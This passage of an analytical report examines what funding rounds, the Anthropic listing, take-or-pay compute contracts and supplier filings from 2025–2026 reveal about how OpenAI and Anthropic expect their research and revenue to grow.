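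Part of what OpenAI told investors in autumn 2026 can already be tested. CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reports that on 29 September a source told Reuters that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, and that shares in its supplier Oracle were up 5.3 per cent. Nine days later the September figure turned out to be almost $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors knew the run rate had passed $40 billion in August, heard from OpenAI that it had grown 70 per cent, and applied that growth to the August figure. The 70 per cent seems to have been correct, but it measured growth from the start of July, when the run rate must have been about $29 billion. Technology shares fell on the correction.

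OpenAI told investors in October that growth had sped up after the launch of Astra and that its run rate would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue growth rose from 18 per cent in the second quarter to nearly 50 per cent in the third, when revenue reached $10 billion.

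It is much less clear that Astra was the cause. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, at first to a limited number of businesses, so it can have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter. Jin and Driebusch, in *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*, had already reported that OpenAI was crediting faster growth to models launched in July. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models and said this increased usage.

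Some investors have written research milestones into their contracts. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and Amazon contain clauses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that outdoes people across a wide range of mental work. If such a clause changes what an investor owes or receives, the investor has a reason to demand proof, and a declaration that AGI had been reached would be far better evidence than an investor presentation. But AGI is a hard standard to enforce. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a fuzzy idea that everyone defines differently, and said people may look back on roughly this model as its arrival.

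### How investors priced Anthropic

Anthropic's listing let a much larger group of investors put a price on a lab. Reports of the resulting valuation mix two measures. At the offer price of $83, the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The fully diluted value, which adds shares that employees and others are due to receive, was about $1.5 trillion.

According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation*, prospective investors were considering a fair value of up to $2 trillion in early October. On 14 October Anthropic briefed large investors at its headquarters in San Francisco. Revenue had grown 45 per cent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, and CNA's *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* reports that some attendees were disappointed. The valuations under discussion fell to $1.4–1.5 trillion. On 5 November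 the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4 per cent, and estimates dropped to $1.2–1.3 trillion, with some investors suggesting $1.1 trillion.

The price then recovered. Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78 and received orders for nearly seven times the number on sale, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. It set the price at $83 on 18 November, although the Nasdaq 100 had lost 4.4 per cent in a week. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, closed at $97.17, and had fallen to $82.78 by 24 November.

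Slower sales growth and a falling market account for the declines. Scarcity probably explains much of the first-day jump. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an estimate that index funds will have to buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year, and an analyst who thought some buyers feared missing out. The shares then fell by a quarter from their opening price in four trading days.

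None of these accounts attributes any change in the price to research progress, even though Anthropic published its prospectus, with its claims about automated research, during this period. Investors may not have been surprised by the claims, since Anthropic had released some of the figures in September, or they may have doubted them. Reported estimates are also an imprecise measure, because investors who hope to buy cheaply have a reason to sound unenthusiastic. In October the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). When professional estimates differ tenfold, a research advance could add a lot to a company's value without anyone being able to identify its effect.

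The founders' sales are a test of Leland and Pyle's model. The seven founders sold 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion, a little over 1 per cent of their holdings, and kept a stake worth nearly $150 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports a filing showing that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than 3.37 million shares the day after the debut. That is one seventh of 23.6 million, so these were almost certainly the shares they had already agreed to sell in the listing.

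Founders who keep 99 per cent of their shares presumably do not expect a collapse, but it would be a mistake to infer much more. The model assumes that owners find it painful to keep their wealth in one place, and someone with $280 million in cash can do so comfortably. Selling a large block at once would also have frightened other buyers.

Anthropic's finances look more like those of a company that has to sell whatever it knows than those of one that can wait. The cash it held in June would have covered more than a year of its purchase commitments but only an eighth of the total. Its earlier fundraising was expensive in hindsight. Observer reports an accounting charge of roughly $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, because convertible notes, which turn into shares, and similar instruments had risen so much in value. That is roughly what existing shareholders gave up to the people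 who had lent on those terms. Managers who foresaw the rise would have preferred ordinary loans, but with an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, Anthropic could hardly have borrowed enough.

Dario Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to use debt at some point. If it does, under Myers and Majluf's model that could mean managers think the shares are undervalued. But large companies with steady income borrow routinely, and borrowing just to get cheaper financing would look the same.

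### Suppliers that buy shares in their customers

Alongside the listing, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, including $10 billion bought by Nvidia. All of them sell chips, memory or cloud capacity, or manufacture chips for others. Suppliers like these may see a lab's orders and technical requirements long before ordinary investors do.

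Chip makers also have a reason to invest that has nothing to do with research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. If the lab couldn't have afforded the chips otherwise, the maker has in effect paid only $3 billion for its shares. It can therefore sensibly invest on much weaker evidence than a pension fund would need. Critics call this circular financing, and worry that AI companies' growth depends partly on money circulating among the same few firms.

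Nvidia's purchase of shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, is a useful comparison. CoreWeave planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 when it listed in March 2025, but demand was weak and it cut the sale to 37.5 million at $40. Dunya News' *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave plans to downsize US IPO, source says* reports that Nvidia was to order $250 million of the shares. CoreWeave also planned to issue $350 million of shares to OpenAI, which had just signed an $11.9 billion contract with it. Nvidia was supporting a customer whose shares other investors were reluctant to buy. Anthropic had no shortage of investors, so its suppliers weren't rescuing its funding round, but they may well have wanted to stay close to a very large customer.

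### Do rounds only follow revenue?

A sceptic would say that valuations rise with sales and the mood of the market and have little to do with research, and comparing valuations with run rates supports this. The 2025 figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* gives Anthropic's run rate for May 2026, and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) gives it for the end of October. OpenAI's valuations are from Inc. Russia (2026) and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, and its latest run rate is from Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

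| Lab and date | Valuation | Latest known run rate | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion (start of 2025) | about 60 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing, fully diluted) | about $1,500 billion | $81 billion | 19 |
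| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | just over $20 billion (end of 2025) | about 40 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1,250 billion | almost $50 billion | 25 |

Investors paid less for each dollar of revenue at every step. They should have paid more and more if they had been learning of breakthroughs before customers did. The ratio of valuation to revenue tends to fall as any company grows, because buyers expect slower growth later, so the decline could hide a modest research premium. The two labs also count revenue differently, as OpenAI leaves out sales made through cloud partners.

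Valuations also reflect market mood. In October OpenAI was discussing a round at $1.4 trillion, but by 6 November, the day after the market's fall, the reported figure was $1.25 trillion. The earlier rise from March's $852 billion gave no early warning of Astra, because reports of talks at $1.2 trillion or more appeared in mid-September, about two weeks after OpenAI launched it.

The best reply to the sceptic is that some private investors see more than sales figures. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to a market in which some buyers have direct but imperfect information. In such a market, the buyer's identity can matter more than the price. In October 2022, Microsoft had used the unreleased model and wanted to invest billions in a company with almost no income. A sovereign wealth fund that joins a round after reading the same growth figures as everyone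 else adds very little evidence of internal progress.

Outsiders rarely know which investors have seen an unreleased model, because those investors have usually promised to keep quiet about it. Leaks from investor meetings are mostly about revenue, which is easy to repeat and matters to the share price. Nadella's account of trying GPT-4 appeared in June 2023, three months after the public could use it.

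## What do cloud and chip contracts say about a lab's expectations?

A long supply contract should be better evidence of what a lab's managers expect than a funding round is. How much better depends on the terms, because a lab can leave some contracts after three months but must keep paying under others until the 2030s.

### How the contracts work

Anthropic has take-or-pay cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which means it owes a minimum sum even if it uses less capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft prospectus on which Reuters based *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The Google contract runs to July 2033 and the Amazon one to April 2036. Anthropic can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

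A company can raise its minimum under a take-or-pay contract within weeks but can hardly lower it. Anthropic's minimum with Microsoft was $31.4 billion in the draft Reuters saw in September and $44.9 billion in the prospectus of 26 October. If Anthropic's managers had lost confidence during those weeks, the minimum would have stayed at $31.4 billion and outsiders would not have noticed.

A chip lease is just as hard to leave. Anthropic's $161.2 billion of leases with Broadcom run for five years and cover TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps to produce. Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that in a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys some of this equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops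 paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose the other $16.5 billion.

Suppliers offer these guarantees and buy labs' shares to sell more chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, adds that lenders have more evidence about Broadcom and Google than about Anthropic, so the guarantees make the debt cheaper.

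Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover lease payments. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses the agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 15 per cent below the market price. A disappointing year might therefore leave Anthropic's shareholders owning less of the company without bankrupting it. That makes the $161.2 billion lease easier to sign, and so weaker evidence of confidence than its size suggests. The revenue conditions may be more informative than the rent, since two well-informed companies had to agree on what Anthropic ought to be able to sell.

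Reserved capacity is an even weaker commitment. Anthropic expects to pay Google and other TPU providers $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity due between 2028 and 2031, but only if they make it available and it meets certain conditions. Tom's Hardware found similar conditions in other contracts. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, can bill Anthropic only for machines it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda, another smaller cloud company, has a $41.3 billion contract, but either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. An analyst who counts all this as future spending assumes that several construction projects will finish on schedule.

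Rentals that can be ended at short notice can change fastest. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the capacity would ramp up in May and June, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The deal was worth up to $84.5 billion by the September draft and up to $120.5 billion by late October, according to Hindustan Times, which put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything in December.

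That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic will pay Broadcom in an average year of its leases. It is also over a third of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest deals. Yet Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

If managers at Anthropic suddenly wanted more compute, outsiders would probably see it first in the SpaceX contract. But a lab risks little by signing a contract it can drop in three months, so the contract is weak evidence of how sure the managers are. The contract's growth may also have little to do with their expectations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and wouldn't sell it all the capacity it needed.

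Some chip contracts let the customer earn shares in the chipmaker. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, starting when it deploys the first gigawatt. Later stages depend on further purchases, on technical and commercial milestones, and on AMD's share price reaching a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the whole warrant would be worth about $96 billion.

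The warrant works as a large rebate, so OpenAI could sensibly sign with less confidence than it would need to buy the same chips at full price. But OpenAI receives the shares in stages and gets none for announcing a plan, so each new block is evidence that it has bought or installed hardware. In Anthropic's deal with AMD, the chipmaker invests in the lab instead. AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and expects to supply it with over $20 billion of capacity.

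### Today's chips and last year's forecast

Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so around the first half of 2025, when its run rate was between $1 billion and $5 billion, it ordered the machines it was using in spring 2026. Sales then grew much faster than the hardware. Part of the apparent sudden gain in efficiency therefore came from a forecast that was too low.

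Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*, cites an estimate by Walid Saad, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, that a one-gigawatt data centre takes three to ten years to build. A lab that needs computing power sooner depends on another company having spare hardware. Anthropic could start using SpaceX's machines within weeks only because SpaceX had already built data centres for its own models.

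Dario Amodei described in February 2026 how this delay affects a lab that expects rapid progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei had a hunch, with about 50% confidence, that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He was less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Large revenues might follow within a year, or take two years or even five.

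Amodei illustrated the danger with round numbers. Anthropic's run rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic would have to order the hardware for $1 trillion in revenue almost at once. A commitment of $1 trillion a year for five years comes to $5 trillion. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (also reported in Fortune, 2026).

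Fivefold growth would produce a run rate of $250 billion by the end of 2027. The company would then be short by $750 billion a year, more than five times the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. Ordering too little wouldn't threaten its survival, so Amodei buys less than his best guess about the technology would justify.

Later events have supported this account. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while the tenfold growth forecast he had been afraid to bet on implied about $68 billion by then. The company also had to buy more compute at short notice in the third quarter.

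Patel objected that a lab with a country of geniuses wouldn't need customers, because it could put the geniuses to work on AI research. Amodei replied that returns to research compute diminish. Raising research from half of a lab's compute to 70 per cent gives a model only about 1.4 times as large, which he considered a small gain for the money. He also said that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that a lab would go bankrupt if its bills came due a year before the geniuses arrived. His claim about diminishing returns is the most open to doubt, since a software-only loop might change how fast they diminish.

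Near the end of this exchange, Patel remarked that Amodei's position seemed compatible with expecting trillions of dollars of value in ten years. Amodei denied that this was his view, but the remark still poses a problem for using contracts as evidence. If a manager who expects a transformation in two years and one who expects it in ten would place similar orders, the orders have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and are almost no evidence of which timeline the manager expects.

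### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

Between late September and mid-November 2026, journalists and then Anthropic itself published a series of totals for its commitments.

| Reported | Total | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | at least $518 billion | Deals with six partners, from a confidential draft |
| October | over $600 billion | A longer list of deals, from a later draft |
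| 26–27 October | up to $807 billion | Press tallies of the deals in the public prospectus, many at their maximum value |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

Most of the rise across the five figures for Anthropic's commitments comes from differences in what each figure counts. If they all measured the same thing, the commitments would have grown by 74 per cent in six weeks, or nearly 10 per cent a week, a rate that would multiply them more than a hundredfold in a year.

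The first total can be reconstructed from Reuters's figures of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and over $20 billion for AMD, which add up to about $518 billion. The first four, which Anthropic largely can't get out of, account for 80 per cent of it. The Wall Street Journal's October total also included up to $86 billion for chips rented from smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda, which brings the sum to $604 billion. The increase therefore probably came more from counting additional contracts than from new orders in early October.

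*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, New York Times, 2026) puts the contracts in the prospectus at up to $807 billion. Tom's Hardware's list gives the same maximum and shows where the extra $203 billion came from. About $150 billion is the top estimate for the reserved TPU capacity, almost certainly the same $150 billion of possible further deals that the Journal left out of its total. Only about $53 billion came from larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google.

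UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports another total from the same prospectus, $542 billion to $567 billion. The total combines the reserved capacity with $417 billion of agreements, which the article dates to the end of 2025. That date is hard to believe, because Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion then. Anthropic probably signed most of the $417 billion later.

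Anthropic's own November total of $895.4 billion covers a longer period and a different set of contracts than the press's total. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that about $320 billion of it was purchase commitments. Most of the rest is presumably leases, some of which run to 2045. The total leaves out deals without fixed amounts, which probably include the reserved TPUs that the press had counted. It is also unlikely to include the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, since Anthropic can cancel most of that.

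Switching from cloud services to leases can raise such a total even if a lab's plans for compute stay the same. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases data centre capacity from outside partners, who supply the property and power and run the sites day to day. For example, it has taken a 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky. A 20-year lease adds 20 years of rent to the total, while a seven-year cloud contract for a similar amount of computing would add only seven years of fees.

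The last two figures use the same definition and differ by only 0.6 per cent. A better measure of growth is Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments excluding equipment leases, which rose nearly fivefold on a consistent basis, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. Rapidly growing sales could explain much of this increase.

### How much revenue do the contracts imply?

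An outsider can turn a commitment into a rough sales forecast. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, as Observer reports. If compute costs are a fraction r of revenue, the revenue that would go with those payments is

revenue = $70.7 billion ÷ r

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, the implied revenue is $70.7 billion divided by 0.58, or about $122 billion. The table shows the implied revenue at other ratios alongside the October run rate of $81 billion.

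| Compute costs as a share of revenue | Where the ratio comes from | Implied revenue | Multiple of October run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251% | Anthropic, early 2025 | $28 billion | 0.3 |
| 67% | Amodei's simplified example of a profitable lab | $106 billion | 1.3 |
| 58% | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $122 billion | 1.5 |
| 48% | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $147 billion | 1.8 |
| 35% | Invented, for a lab that is very short of compute | $202 billion | 2.5 |

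Anthropic's actual ratios from two consecutive quarters give sales estimates $25 billion apart. An outsider doesn't know which ratio the managers had in mind, and that ratio partly depends on their research plans. If they planned to spend more of their compute on research, they would accept a higher ratio, and the same $70.7 billion commitment would fit a lower sales forecast.

The $70.7 billion used in the calculation is also a minimum, because it leaves out deals without a fixed amount and Anthropic can buy more capacity at short notice, as it did in the third quarter. The ratios come from accounting expenses, which may not match the payments due in the same year. So $122 billion is better read as a rough lower estimate of what Anthropic's managers expected than as their forecast.

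Later years require more revenue. Mint reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due through 2030. After the first year's $70.7 billion, that leaves an average of roughly $117 billion a year, which at the two most recent ratios implies annual revenue of about $200 billion to $240 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) likewise concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. Because Anthropic's run rate grew from about $10 billion to $81 billion in ten months, reaching that revenue implies a sharp slowdown in growth and doesn't require a research breakthrough.

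### What OpenAI announced and what it signed

In February 2026, OpenAI cut its planned spending from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, but the cut was smaller than it looks because the totals cover different periods. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the first as a total over eight years, while the second runs to 2030. Spread evenly, that is a drop from $175 billion a year to about $120 billion. If OpenAI had always meant to spend more in the later years, the reduction up to 2030 was smaller still. The new plan was also very large for a company with revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, a figure given in Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*.

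The $1.4 trillion included both binding contracts and much vaguer plans. In autumn 2025 OpenAI had contracts to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and it had reportedly agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion. These total $588 billion, very close to the February figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the contracts run past 2030, but it suggests that much of what OpenAI gave up in February had never been a firm order.

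An announced investment can shrink before it becomes binding, as Nvidia's in OpenAI did. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent, which usually doesn't bind either side. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of its systems. Two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never sign a definitive agreement. *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the plan became a $30 billion purchase of shares in early 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said this investment might be the last before OpenAI goes public. OpenAI was still due to receive Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems in autumn 2026.

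Nvidia also cut its initial financing guarantee for a data centre that OpenAI plans to use in Ohio, from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The new guarantee backs a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). If the original covered all 8 gigawatts, the guarantee per gigawatt fell from about $31 billion to at most $28 billion. Nvidia had mostly postponed its decision on the second half of the site, so the cut is weak evidence that anyone had lost faith in OpenAI.

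OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about seven months after the February cut, so the cut was not a sign of weak research. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI's next revision, in a July presentation, raised its planned compute spending by 43 per cent and lowered its projected cash burn to $278 billion. OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18 per cent in the second quarter, so recent sales don't easily explain the change. Its managers presumably knew a good deal about Astra by then and may have expected it to sell well.

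This is probably the closest any of these spending figures comes to revealing unreleased progress, but it came too late to be useful. Stan's article appeared on 19 September, 16 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

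## What do suppliers' and cloud companies' earnings and filings show?

A supplier's accounts can reveal a lab's order even when the lab doesn't announce it, and analysts on the supplier's earnings calls are eager to know who is buying. Three contracts from 2025 and 2026 are dated precisely enough to calculate how long outsiders took to learn of each order, identify the lab and find out what it wanted the hardware for.

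### Broadcom's unnamed customer

Broadcom develops custom AI chips with a handful of very large buyers. On 4 September 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that a prospective customer had placed production orders in the previous quarter, becoming its fourth such buyer. The orders were for more than $10 billion of racks, which are cabinets of connected chips, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tan didn't name the buyer. When an analyst asked why he now expected faster growth in 2026, he attributed most of it to the new customer.

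The Financial Times wrongly reported that the customer for the $10 billion order was OpenAI, which journalists already knew was designing a chip with Broadcom. The Decoder's *OpenAI to mass-produce custom AI chips with Broadcom* added that several sources had confirmed this. On 13 October, Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, appeared on television with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to present a separate and much larger project. He said he would love a $10 billion purchase order from Brockman, but "He has not given me that PO yet", as CNBC's *Broadcom’s chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn’t OpenAI* (2025) reported. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* acknowledged making the same mistake, and pointed out that Kawwas hadn't strictly answered the question.

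SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s stock falls despite another crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2025) dates the next earnings call to 11 December. On that call, Tan identified the customer as Anthropic, which was buying racks of Google's TPUs. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion of hardware for delivery in late 2026. Tan also mentioned a fifth customer with a $1 billion order, but declined to say whether it was OpenAI.

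GMT8Press (2025) gives 3 August as the end of the quarter in which the first order arrived, so Anthropic placed it between early May and that date. The order was therefore disclosed at least 32 days and at most about four months after Anthropic placed it. The customer's name became public 98 days after that disclosure, though a careful reader might have guessed it in October, when Google and Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs.

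Attributing the order to OpenAI also made it look less bold than it was. OpenAI's run rate in June 2025 was about $10 billion, so the order would have been roughly a year's revenue. Anthropic's run rate was still only $5 billion in the late summer, and its two orders together, at $21 billion, were about four times that. Anthropic's managers clearly expected very fast growth, but they could have expected it from sales alone. The tenfold yearly growth that Amodei described would have taken the run rate to roughly $100 billion by the end of 2026, and $21 billion of hardware is modest by comparison.

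### Oracle's contract with OpenAI

On 30 June 2025 Oracle disclosed in a filing that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year, without naming the customer. Oracle described the contract as new business for its current fiscal year, and Fierce Network's *Oracle poised for explosive growth with $30B cloud deal* reports that the previous one ended on 31 May, so Oracle disclosed the contract at most 29 days after signing it. Daryl Schoolar, an analyst at Recon Analytics, told Fierce Network that the customer might be OpenAI but was perhaps more likely to be G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

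The press identified the customer as OpenAI after about three days. w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle* (2025), published on 3 July, relays the reports by the Financial Times and Bloomberg. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published on 22 July, confirmed the 4.5 gigawatts but gave no price.

On 9 September Oracle (2025) announced that its remaining performance obligations, or contracted sales not yet delivered, had risen 359 per cent in a year to $455 billion. It attributed the rise to four contracts with three customers, again unnamed. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years from 2027. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*, Oracle had added $317 billion of contracts in the quarter,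 so OpenAI alone accounted for nearly all of the increase. Analysts quickly warned that Oracle was depending heavily on one unproven customer (Fortune, 2025).

The reported price also rose over the summer, from more than $30 billion a year in Oracle's June filing to $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI may have enlarged the deal, or the June figure may have described an early year of a contract whose payments rise over time. Either way, an analyst working from the July reports would have underestimated OpenAI's commitment by about half.

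Outsiders learned less about what the capacity was for. In its July announcement, OpenAI mentioned jobs, economic growth and America's lead in AI. It also said the first machines at the Texas site, which were already running early training and customer workloads, were serving its "next-generation frontier research". It didn't say how the 4.5 gigawatts would be split between research and customers, so in that sense the attribution lag hasn't ended.

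### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported on 6 May 2026 that Anthropic would use more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Anthropic said the chips would handle requests from Claude Pro and Max subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Anthropic also raised its usage limits. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told a developer conference the same day that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when Anthropic had planned for ten times.

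The price became public two weeks later, on 20 May, when SpaceX published a prospectus that put it at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic confirmed the figure to Business Insider. Both companies were still private in early May, so outsiders probably learned the price so soon only because SpaceX was about to sell shares. According to capefearadvisors, SEC staff asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing the contract, in a letter that became public on 13 July.

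The deal may be as informative about SpaceX as about Anthropic. SpaceX's own lab, xAI, makes the Grok models and competes with Anthropic, yet SpaceX rented out all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while it trained Grok 5 at a second site. A lab that expected its own researchers and customers to use all those chips would probably have kept them. But SpaceX also needed the money. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* puts the quarterly operating loss of SpaceX's AI division at $2.469 billion, and Anthropic's payments at the full rate would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter.

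### How long each fact took to come out

The table compares the three cases. It counts the lab's name as known only when one of the two companies gave it.

| Contract | Signed | First public trace | Company names the lab | Price becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom and Anthropic | early May to 3 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 11 December 2025, 98 days later | 4 September 2025, the same day |
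| Oracle and OpenAI | 1 to 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 22 July 2025, 22 days later | 10 September 2025, 72 days later, in the press |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | 1 to 6 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 6 May 2026, the same day | 20 May 2026, 14 days later |

The lags follow no clear trend, and the companies' motives explain the differences well enough. In May 2026, Anthropic needed to reassure frustrated subscribers. In September 2025, Broadcom wanted investors to know about the sale but had no reason to name the buyer. Only the SpaceX deal had a clear purpose, which was to serve customers.

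Smaller suppliers again gave more detail than larger ones. TeraWulf, a small data-centre company, reported in July 2026 that it had leased about 401 megawatts in Kentucky to Anthropic for delivery between late 2027 and early 2028. CoreWeave, a much larger supplier, announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic in April, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but capefearadvisors searched its 2026 filings and found no mention of the lab. When Broadcom guaranteed a financing for Anthropic's chips, it named the lab in its press release but referred to "a customer" in its filing. Analysts who read only formal filings will therefore miss some easily available evidence.

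### How quickly do share prices absorb such news?

Oracle's shares rose about 36 per cent on 10 September 2025, even though OpenAI had confirmed its very large deal with Oracle seven weeks earlier. Efrati wrote in *OpenAI's Spending Spree is Reordering the Cloud Market* that he had expected the share price to reflect the revenue already.

Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini studied delays of this kind in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (2008). They used US companies' reports of customers above the 10 per cent threshold to build a list of 11,484 supplier–customer pairs between 1980 and 2004. Each month they ranked suppliers by their customers' share performance in the previous month. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the top fifth of suppliers and betting against the bottom fifth.

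The strategy earned more than 1.5 per cent a month after adjustment for common risks, or roughly 18 per cent a year. If investors had taken account of the customers' news straight away, the two groups should have performed about equally well in the following month. One example is Coastcast, which made golf club heads and sold about half its output to Callaway. In June 2001 Callaway cut its profit forecast and its shares lost about 30 per cent in two days. Coastcast's share price barely moved at first, then fell by about a fifth over the next two months.

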